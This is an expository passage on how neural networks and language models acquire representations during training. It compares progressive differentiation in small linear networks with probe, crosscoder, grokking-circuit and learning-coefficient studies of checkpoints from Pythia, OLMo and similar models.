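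The simplifications matter, though. The model leaves out the network that normally computes each context's internal vector and lets that vector take any value. Two almost identical sentences therefore start with nothing in common, as the canary and the robin do in Rumelhart's network. Language models also train on a different error, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct word. And this text is entirely about organisms. In ordinary text, the strongest modes might separate nouns from verbs long before any mode separates animals from plants.

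Word2vec, the older method that gives each word a vector, is simple enough to solve more completely. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) cites a paper of February 2025, *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, which works out the training of such models as formulas. The simplest model of this type shows the mechanism. It starts from a table of how much more often two words occur near each other than their separate frequencies would suggest, and it adjusts the vectors until the product of any two words' vectors matches their entry. Each word's vector appears on both sides of such products. If the vectors start small, the strength *a* of each pattern in the table therefore grows in proportion to

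a(s − a)

where *s* is its final strength. This is the growth equation of a linear network with a hidden layer, so the model learns the patterns one after another, strongest first.

However, words that occur together are often not the same kind of thing. In an invented example, *dog* and *leash* score 0.6 together, as do *shark* and *reef*. *Dog* and *shark* score 0.2, as do *leash* and *reef*. The other pairs score 0, and every word scores 1 with itself. The pattern that separates *dog* and *leash* from *shark* and *reef* has a strength of 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0 = 1.4. The pattern that separates the two animals from the other two words has a strength of 1 − 0.6 + 0.2 − 0 = 0.6. This model would learn a word's subject more than twice as fast as whether it names an animal. A word model can therefore learn in stages and still learn subjects first and taxonomy late.

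### What appears early in training

Researchers had studied the order in which language models learn well before these theories. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, tracked a recurrent model, which reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. They compared its internal activations with those of networks trained for other tasks, and found that it learned parts of speech earlier than topics. Neither kind of category contains the other, since nouns and verbs occur in every topic. The result is therefore evidence about the relative strength of grammar and subject matter, but not about whether models learn broad categories before narrow ones.

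A second early result comes closer. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2022 that a language model's predictions first approach the overall frequencies of words, regardless of context. The predictions then shift toward the frequencies of words given the previous word, and later given the previous two. The first stage is the language-model version of the base rates that Rubruck and colleagues studied.

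The later stages also resemble differentiation. At first the model treats all contexts alike. It next groups them by their last word, then splits each group by the word before that. These groups form a tree, which the model learns from the broadest group down. But the tree sorts contexts by their final words, so it has no branch for a category of meaning such as animals.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, timed the first stage in two models from Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. The 1-billion-parameter model's predictions came closest to plain word frequencies at step 128 of 143,000, and the 410-million-parameter model's at step 256. Each step covers about 2 million tokens, so both models were past this stage within the first 600 million of their 300 billion training tokens.

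Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know when training works on a particular concept. They examined 12 kinds of information at 19 checkpoints, starting from step 1. These included statistics of short word sequences, parts of speech, grammatical relations between words, and broad kinds of noun and verb. For each kind, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the information from the model's activations. The probe's weights pick out a few directions in activation space, which stand for the concept.

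They then calculated how sensitive the model's prediction error was to small changes in its activations, and measured the share π of this sensitivity that lay along the concept's directions. If the concept has *k* directions and the activations have *d* dimensions, randomly chosen directions would get a share of about *k*/*d*. The first score compares the two:

engagement = log₂(π / (k/d))

A probe can also succeed by memorising a label for each word. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues trained another probe on random labels and subtracted its score from the first probe's. They call the difference Concept Energy. For example, with 10 directions out of 1,000, the random share is 1%. If the real concept gets 8%, its score is log₂(8/1) = 3. If the random labels get 2%, their score is log₂(2/1) = 1, so the Concept Energy is 2.

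For the grammatical and semantic categories, Concept Energy mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000. The first peak came before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. That result depends on using the first peak. The step by which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated came before the probe's steepest improvement for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model and after it for 3, with the other 5 too close to order.

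The method closely resembles Rogers and McClelland's earlier measurements of the error signals that reached the canary's representation. Researchers could use Concept Energy to make the same comparison of broad and narrow distinctions in a language model. But Wang and colleagues sorted nouns at only one level, into 12 classes such as person, location, artifact and communication, so their results can't show whether a model separates living things from artifacts before it separates birds from fish.

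They also found that a model's behaviour can lag well behind its representations. In the smaller model, a probe for whether the coming verb should be singular or plural improved fastest at around step 300, but the model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest at around step 1,400. Studies that use a model's answers to date when it learned a concept may therefore give too late a date.

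### A shared order of skills

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, asked whether different models acquire skills in the same order, even though nobody arranges the training text from easy to hard. They call the idea that models do so the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. They tested it with 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. The simple tasks include copying a string, turning a verb into its "-ing" form, translating a word and naming a country's capital. The composite tasks chain simple steps together, so that *run* becomes "RUNNING" and *child* becomes "nerdlihc" ("children" reversed). An answer counts only if it matches exactly.

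The models came from four families: OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 from the Allen Institute for AI, two models from the LLM360 project, and Pythia. They had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues sampled about 20 checkpoints for each model, all within the first trillion tokens of training, and counted a skill as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%.

They compared the resulting orders with Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a task's places in two lists of *n* tasks, and no places are tied, the correlation is

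ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation between two lists is 1 when they agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. In a list of five tasks, swapping two separate pairs of neighbours gives 0.8. Across the 45 pairs of the ten models, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. The models learned copying and simple pronoun questions first, then changing case, then changing the forms of words, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, and finally harder and composite tasks. The agreement held even between models trained on very different mixtures of text, including one that had seen a lot of code.

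When Liu and colleagues changed the threshold, counting a skill as learned once a model reached half of its own best accuracy, the mean correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair it was below 0.1. They suggest that weak models distort this measure. For example, a model whose best accuracy on a task is 10% passes the threshold at 5%, when it still can't do the task.

That is plausible, but in the exact solution a relative threshold would preserve the order, because strong modes reach half of their own final strength sooner than weak ones. Given the drop, it is unclear whether the models share an order of learning or mainly an order of difficulty, in which every model passes 80% early on easy tasks. Liu and colleagues also tied all the tasks that a model never learned for last place, so tasks that no model learned raise the agreement.

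### Parts before wholes, and broad before narrow

Composite tasks emerged no earlier than their parts in 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues counted. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its parts, and in 3 it emerged before both.

Some of this order follows from arithmetic. Suppose a composite succeeds only when both steps succeed, and the steps fail independently. A model that does each step correctly 80% of the time then does the composite correctly 64% of the time, and it needs about 89% on each step to reach 80% on the composite. The composite would therefore reach 80% later than its steps even if the model needed no extra learning to combine them. Fourteen of the 38 composites involve reversing a word, and these usually stayed at zero accuracy throughout training. A composite that never emerges can't come before its parts, so these tasks would fit the hypothesis automatically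 if the count includes them.

The three strong exceptions all involved giving a first letter. The simple version of that task uses a whole sentence ("the cat went up the tree", answer *t*), while the composites use a single word (*AFGHANISTAN*, answer *a*). The composite may have been the easier task, in which case the exceptions suggest a problem with the test items more than with the hypothesis.

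Liu and colleagues also averaged each model's activations on each task, over prompts the model had answered correctly. They then predicted the learning curve of each held-out composite from the curves of tasks with similar averages. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. Predicting from the simple tasks alone increased the average error by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. Composites therefore seem to share something that their parts don't contain, perhaps the chaining of steps.

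None of these results shows progressive differentiation. To produce "nerdlihc", a model has to form the plural of "child" and reverse it, so the task depends on both steps. Learning *canary* doesn't depend on learning *animal* in this way. Rumelhart's network learns *animal* first because of coherent covariation.

The two orders should also lead to different mistakes. Progressive differentiation produces illusory correlations such as the flying salmon, but there is no reason to expect them in a model that can form plurals and can't yet reverse words.

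The two orders can be opposite, as in Favero's artificial grammars, where a learner has to work from the parts up to the whole.

### Hierarchies in finished models

Language models certainly end up with hierarchies. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied four finished models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen3. They used chains such as *Osaka*, *Japan*, *Eastern Asia* and *Asia*, in five domains. For each domain and each step of a chain, they estimated a linear map from the model's activation for the lower term to its activation for the higher one:

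R(s) = Ws + b

Here *s* is the activation for a city such as *Osaka*, and the weights *W* and vector *b* are the same for every city in the set. Running the map backwards from *Japan* gives a direction that marks things as part of Japan. To test these directions, Sakata and colleagues checked whether a new term's activation pointed most strongly towards its correct parent, and whether editing activations changed the model's answer. For example, they subtracted the direction for France from the activation for *Paris*, added the direction for Germany, and checked whether the model now favoured Germany. The table gives the results for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, alongside those of a simpler method that averages the activations of each parent's members.

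| Domain | Correct parent, averaging | Correct parent, linear map | Successful edits, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| locations | 41% | 68% | 67% |
| research topics | 29% | 52% | 35% |
| persons | 47% | 89% | 65% |
| organizations | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| organisms | 44% | 72% | 57% |

The test terms came from branches left out of the maps' training. For example, maps trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania were tested on Asia and Africa. But Sakata and colleagues had first removed the facts the models got wrong in a multiple-choice test, so the scores measure how the models store what they know.

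Each domain used its own small set of directions, about 150 to 250 out of several thousand, and the arrangement within these sets was similar from one domain to another. This similarity is relevant to the theory because a network that learned from shared structure in one domain might arrange another domain with the same structure in the same way. However, it does not show the order in which the levels were learned, since Dominé and colleagues had shown that a linear network can reach a full hierarchy with all its levels emerging together.

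The model placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but also in Eastern Asia, getting the broad category right and the narrow one wrong. It made the opposite error with the dolphin, which it correctly classed as a cetacean but then called a fish. Sakata and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so they can't show which kind of error is more common. An error at the end of training also need not be left over from the middle of training.

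Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, tested whether finished models had learned who did what to whom from next-word prediction alone. They trained four small models, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters outside the word vectors, on Wikipedia text. They then froze the main layers and trained a simple probe to find, for instance, who took a walk in "The dog took a long walk in the park". The overlap between the words the probe picked out and the correct ones was 36% to 45% for the trained models and 24% to 26% for untrained ones. It was 45% to 66% when they trained each whole model on the task.

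So next-word prediction teaches part of this skill. But the reader's training also adjusted the word vectors, and probes on unmodified activations scored only 10% to 26%, though these used far fewer examples. Griffiths and Musolesi compared checkpoints only during the later training on the task itself, when the deepest layers changed most. Their comparison of four model sizes can't replace tracking one model over time, because a small model at the end of training may not resemble a large one partway through. Semantic roles such as agent and location also aren't levels of a hierarchy.

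### Semantic structure across checkpoints

Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, followed the Allen Institute's one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model through training, using 30 of its 267 published checkpoints. At each one, they recorded the model's activations for several hundred uses of words, drawn from WordNet and centred on the many senses of *break*, *cut*, *run* and *play*. They then compared the shape of the whole cloud of activations across checkpoints.

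Their measure comes from topology. It links all points that lie within a given distance of one another, then slowly increases that distance. Isolated points join into clusters, clusters merge, and loops appear and fill in. The measure records the distances at which these changes happen. The merging distances resemble the heights of the joins in Rogers and McClelland's cluster trees. To check that the measure detects lost distinctions, Ashoff and Rodu trained a Llama model, more and more aggressively, to define every word as "to go to an aquarium", and the measure tracked the loss.

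During the main stage of OLMo-2's training, the cloud generally moved away from its shape in the untrained model, but inconsistently, with some checkpoints out of line with their neighbours. Ashoff and Rodu suggest that this inconsistency suits a stage meant for exploring a domain. The shape settled in the final stage, when the learning rate falls to zero. This settling is weak evidence about meaning, because any network's weights change less as the learning rate falls.

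The inconsistent trend is not evidence for or against progressive differentiation, because the measure records the distances at which groups merge but not which items are in them. A model that separated birds from fish could produce the same record as one that separated red things from yellow things. The words were also mostly verbs in different senses, which do not form a tree of kinds like Quillian's. Other researchers have followed individual features across checkpoints using crosscoders, which are dictionaries of features trained jointly on several copies of a model.

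Researchers could test this order directly with existing tools by fitting Sakata and colleagues' maps, one for each level of a hierarchy, at every checkpoint of a single model and recording when each level becomes readable. To allow for lucky guesses, the test would need random groups like those Malashin and colleagues used for images.

The choice of checkpoints would matter as much. In Pythia, Concept Energy for kinds of noun peaked by about step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues say their checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, so a model might finish separating animals from artifacts before the second one. Pythia's published checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 cover that early period.

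## Following representations through training as a method of interpretation

Dominé and colleagues showed that a trained linear network can represent a hierarchy of categories without having learned the broad ones first. The final hierarchy looks much the same either way, so you need a record of training to know whether the network learned the broad categories first.

The order in which a representation changes can also help explain its final form. Rogers and McClelland could trace the grouping of robins with canaries to coherent covariation because they had looked inside Rumelhart's network during training. Researchers who study modern networks this way call the approach developmental interpretability. They depend on saved checkpoints, and many use Pythia, which Stella Biderman and colleagues released in 2023 with 154 checkpoints from the untrained network to step 143,000.

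### Maps and similarity scores

Rogers and McClelland plotted patterns from ten snapshots of training together. Distances between snapshots can be compared within a single run because the same units carry the representation throughout. Two runs that start from different random weights don't share coordinates, so a researcher has to rotate one set of patterns to match the other before plotting them together.

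A flat map can also show structure that isn't there. If four items end up exactly 1 unit from one another, no four points on a page can match those distances. The closest fit is a square with sides of 0.85 and diagonals of 1.21, so each item seems to have two near neighbours and a distant one. Any groups on such a map are worth checking against the original distances.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids both the map and the problem of coordinates. For each snapshot, one subtracts the average pattern and lists how similar every pair of items is, which gives a table K for one snapshot and L for the other. The index compares the two tables:

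CKA = ΣKL / √(ΣK² × ΣL²)

The sums run over all entries. The index is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other and 0 if the tables have no pattern in common.

The four-item linear network shows how the index can mislead. The table compares the network's hidden patterns at several times during training with its final ones, using the formula for the growth of each mode.

| Time | Animals against plants | Canary against salmon | CKA with the finished network |
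|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.96 |
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 37% | 5% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 95% | 29% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 0.99 |

The index is high at the start because it ignores the size of the patterns. The formula assumes that every mode starts at the same tiny strength, and the resulting tiny differences happen to have nearly the right proportions. A network with random weights would start at some other value. The index then falls while the network learns to tell animals from plants, and it is already 0.90 when the canary and the salmon have barely separated. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the narrow distinctions have formed, and a change in the score doesn't show which distinction changed. The topological measure that Ashoff and Rodu used on OLMo-2 has the same weakness.

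### Probes at each checkpoint

A probe targets one named distinction, such as singular versus plural, so it avoids that ambiguity. Researchers train a new probe at each checkpoint and plot the accuracies. The plot shows when the activations contain the information, which may be well before the network uses it. At time 2, the four-item network activates *fly* at 0.35 for the canary and 0.30 for the salmon, so its output hardly distinguishes them. But their hidden patterns already differ a little, and a probe with large enough weights could tell them apart perfectly.

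Wang and colleagues point out that studies of this kind assume a probe's improvement tracks what the model is learning, and that nobody has independently validated this assumption. In their own measurements, probe accuracy usually rose and then levelled off, while Concept Energy, their measure of how strongly the training error bears on a concept, sometimes peaked more than once. Training may therefore continue to shape how the model represents a concept after the probe has stopped improving.

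Removing the information tests whether a model uses it. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found the directions that a probe relied on, deleted them from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed. Arora and colleagues looked for directions that directly change a model's output when altered, and followed those effects through training to see when particular grammatical mechanisms appeared.

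### Tracking a known circuit

A circuit is a set of weights and units that together carry out one computation. Researchers who know a network's circuit can measure how much of it exists at each checkpoint. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) did this for grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, abruptly, begins to answer new ones correctly.

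Their task was addition on a clock face with 113 hours, so that 60 + 70 = 17. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others until about epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

They then worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. To score a possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b*, it adds up

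cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine is 1 when *c* is correct. With *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With *k* = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so the sum of the five waves leaves the correct answer well ahead. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies, it improved slightly.

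This gave them two measures to follow through training. The restricted loss is the network's error when only the five key frequencies remain, so it falls as the circuit forms. The excluded loss is the error without those frequencies, and it measures how much the network still relies on memorised answers. Both changed smoothly, long before the jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues divided training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The jump came during cleanup, when the method for adding was already in place and weight decay (a steady pull on all weights towards zero) removed what the network had memorised.

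*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied the same measures to networks that learned other mathematical operations. In one network, memorisation lasted about 2,000 epochs, the circuit formed between epochs 2,200 and 87,000, and the error on new examples dropped suddenly only after that. Dating the learning by performance on new examples would have placed it tens of thousands of epochs too late.

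These measures require someone to reverse-engineer the finished network first, and even then a circuit's strength can't always be measured. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats the network as a mixture of a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The circuits' strengths can't be measured directly, so the paper uses the score each circuit gives the correct answer instead. It also has to assume that no other circuits matter much, which is reasonable for clock arithmetic but not for a model trained on web text.

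### The shape of the loss surface

Some researchers look for stages without knowing any circuit in advance. They measure how flat the loss surface is around the current weights, using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. The quantity they use is the local learning coefficient (LLC). If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then, apart from a logarithmic factor, V shrinks in proportion to

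ε^LLC

as ε shrinks. With one weight *w* and a loss of w², the range of acceptable weights has a width of 2√ε, so the LLC is ½. With a loss of w⁴ the valley is flatter, the width is 2ε^(¼) and the LLC is ¼. The single mode of a linear network has two weights, *c* and *d*, and a loss of ½(s − cd)². Its minimum is a whole curve, because *c* can grow while *d* shrinks. Only one direction raises the loss, so the LLC is ½, the same as for a single weight.

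Nobody can compute these volumes for a large network, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint, they run a program that takes many small random steps, favouring low loss and staying near the checkpoint. The estimate is the average amount by which the loss at these steps exceeds the loss at the checkpoint, multiplied by a constant that depends on the number of examples and the sampling settings. In a flat region, many nearby points also have low loss, so the estimate is small.

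The theory predicts stages in Bayesian inference, where a learner weighs possible solutions by how well they fit *n* examples. The favoured solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + LLC × ln n

Suppose a complex solution has a loss lower by 0.01 than a simple one and a local learning coefficient (LLC) higher by 10. Bayesian inference favors the simple solution until there are about 9,100 examples, then switches abruptly to the complex one. Ordinary training doesn't perform Bayesian inference, and how far this result applies to it is an open question.

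In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) of two small transformers throughout training. They placed the boundaries between stages where the smoothed LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage. Their language model, with about 3 million weights, went through five stages. It learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common short sequences, and then formed induction heads in two steps.

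Induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mary Smith" appears once and "Mary" appears again, they raise the probability of "Smith". A previous-token head first records at each position which token came before it, so the position of "Smith" stores "Mary". At the second "Mary", an induction head finds that position and copies "Smith". Hoogland and colleagues found that the previous-token heads formed in one stage of training and the induction heads in the next, as one would expect if induction heads depend on this information.

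The other model learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned the best answer it could give without using the examples, much as Rubruck and colleagues' networks began with base rates. It learned to use the examples only later.

Runs from different random weights had similar stage boundaries, and other measures of curvature did not show them as clearly. However, the theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and Hoogland and colleagues estimated it throughout training. They also drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes that matched them. With enough measures, some will change in almost any interval, although the fit with the known parts of the induction circuit makes coincidence less likely here. Hoogland and colleagues cite the work of Rogers and McClelland and of Saxe as the theory of stages in linear networks, and hope that measuring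 flatness will help extend it to transformers.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder produces a list of candidate concepts, so researchers don't have to choose them beforehand. It builds on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents another network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary of thousands. Each entry, or feature, has a direction in activation space, and researchers label it by reading the text that activates it most strongly.

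Separate dictionaries for separate checkpoints would be hard to compare, because nothing would match an entry in one with an entry in another. A crosscoder therefore learns one dictionary for all of them. It takes in the activations that several checkpoints produce for the same token and computes a single list of feature strengths *f*. It then reconstructs the activations at each checkpoint *c* from that list:

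x̂(c) = W(c)f + b(c)

The weights W(c) contain a direction for every feature at checkpoint c. Training penalises reconstruction errors and active features with long directions, so a feature that a checkpoint doesn't need ends up with a direction of almost zero length there. A feature's lengths across checkpoints therefore give a rough history of when it existed.

A feature can exist without affecting what the model does. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore dated features by their influence on a task. They used sentence beginnings such as "The octopi", where the model should prefer *have* to *has*. For each one they took

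m = log p(wrong word) − log p(correct word)

A feature's indirect effect is the amount by which *m* rises when the feature is set to zero. If *m* goes from −1.0 to −0.4, the effect is 0.6, and the feature was helping. Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients instead of removing each feature in turn. Ignoring signs, the relative indirect effect is a feature's effect at one checkpoint divided by the sum of its effects at all the checkpoints compared. If the effects at an early, middle and late checkpoint are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the relative effects are 60%, 30% and 10%.

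Because the measure ignores sign, a feature that helps by 0.3 at one checkpoint and harms by 0.3 at another gets an equal share for each. Bayazit and colleagues checked the measure by removing the ten most influential features for each task, one at a time. In one comparison of early Pythia checkpoints, the relative indirect effect had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the results of removal, compared with 0.32 for the lengths of the features' directions. In some comparisons of OLMo checkpoints, the lengths correlated slightly better. Since the measure is an estimate of the effect of removal, the check mainly shows that the estimate is accurate.

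### From single words to general classes

Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed sharply and trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of them. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. The table shows how the influence of some features was divided among three checkpoints.

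| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns made from verbs, as in "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the influential features tended to detect single words or word pieces, and later ones detected whole grammatical classes. This shift continued after accuracy had levelled off. The later features didn't fully replace the early ones, since the "woman" feature kept a third of its influence at the end.

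BLOOM, a multilingual model, showed a similar change across languages. Early in training, it had a detector for main verbs that responded only to English, and most of the features shared between languages detected punctuation. Later checkpoints had features for relative pronouns and for the idea of a boss that worked in several languages. The overlap between some languages' most important features fell slightly before it rose. Even at the end of training, Hindi shared little with the other languages except punctuation features.

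In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared 32 checkpoints at once instead of two or three. They trained crosscoders on Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using up to 98,304 features for the smaller one. Some features already existed in the untrained network, but these mostly carried information about single tokens and faded during training. Most others began to form around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, within the period when Bayazit and colleagues saw accuracy rise. Before that, the models mainly learned how often words occur and which words follow which.

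Features that respond to the preceding token appeared roughly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while most induction features and features for a particular kind of context appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme). More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so timing accounted for about a tenth of the variation in complexity.

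The specific-to-general path seems to contradict progressive differentiation because the two kinds of learner start in opposite states. Rumelhart's network begins with nearly the same pattern for every item and has to learn to separate them. A language model starts with a different random vector for each token, so *canary* and *salmon* already differ before training, and the model has to learn which tokens belong together.

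Both patterns can therefore occur in one network. Suppose each word's representation is the sum of its own vector, of length 1, and a vector shared by its class, of length *g*. When *g* is 0, every pair of words is 1.41 apart. When *g* grows to 1, the canary and the robin are still 1.41 apart, but the canary and the salmon are 2.0 apart. A crosscoder would find word features first and class features later, while a plot of distances would show birds moving away from fish.

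Progressive differentiation would then concern the order in which class features form, for example whether a feature for animals forms before one for birds. Neither crosscoder study tested this, because the features they describe, such as those for prepositions and "-ans", aren't broader and narrower versions of the same category.

*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) used artificial data with a known hidden hierarchy. The transformer first relied on pairs and triples of neighbouring symbols, using only its early layers. The deeper hidden structure appeared later, in its middle layers. Favero found the same bottom-up order in his grammars. This order concerns how much context a model can use, not how broad its categories are.

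The crosscoders may also underrepresent broad features early in training. Ge and colleagues' training penalised features that were active very often, which disfavours classes as broad as *noun*. Bayazit and colleagues left unlabelled some influential early features that they could not interpret. If any of these marked a broad but vague distinction, the early features as a whole would look more specific than they were.

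### Matching features across checkpoints

When matching features across checkpoints, crosscoders can wrongly combine unrelated concepts in one dictionary entry or split one concept over several entries. Ge and colleagues argue that the first error would produce features with no consistent meaning, which they did not find, but they did find the second. Three features in their largest dictionary all responded to long stretches of repeated text, and each existed only during its own part of training. Larger dictionaries split the concept into more entries, although the model at each checkpoint after step 2,000 used almost exactly one of them. What looks like three concepts replacing one another may therefore be one concept split by a large dictionary.

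A crosscoder uses essentially the same list of feature strengths at every checkpoint, which matters for studying progressive differentiation. A feature can become stronger or weaker during training, and its direction can rotate, but the set of tokens that activate it hardly changes. If a network gradually narrowed a category from animals to birds, the crosscoder would have to represent this as one feature fading and another growing. It would then be hard to tell whether the old category had split or been replaced by a new one.

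The dictionary also describes some checkpoints better than others. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with reconstructions from their three-checkpoint crosscoder, the prediction error rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 at 286 billion. They attribute the difference to the earlier model's higher error before the replacement. Even so, the dictionary leaves out more of what the finished model uses, and it may miss fine distinctions learned late.

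### Order and cause

Removing a feature from a checkpoint shows whether the model depends on it at that stage of training. In Ge and colleagues' smaller model, removing a few dozen features disrupted subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns formed before features that recognise phrases like "near the desk", but this order doesn't show that the plural features caused the others to form.

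To test what causes a development, researchers have to change the training. Nanda and colleagues trained networks without weight decay or other regularisation and found that the networks did not grok. Rubruck and colleagues also changed the training, by removing the overlap between their digit images. For induction heads, the equivalent test would be to stop previous-token heads from forming and see whether induction heads still appear. Without that test, the order in which the two kinds of head form suggests that induction heads need previous-token heads, but the way an induction head works is better evidence.

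Such experiments are easiest when the researcher knows the structure of the data. Rogers and McClelland wrote the facts their network learned, so they knew that a branch for birds should appear and could tell when it was missing or wrong. Researchers don't have this knowledge of web text. Bayazit and colleagues warn that their feature labels are partly subjective and that a model may use concepts people have no words for. Labels are also based on the texts that activate a feature most, which may show only the clearest cases of a wider category.

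When the structure is known, researchers can also predict a change before it happens, which is a stricter test than matching changes to events afterwards. In a deep linear network, they can calculate the approximate time of every split before training begins from the table of facts and the size of the starting weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the evidence for the local learning coefficient is still largely retrospective, and nobody has yet used it to predict a transition in advance.
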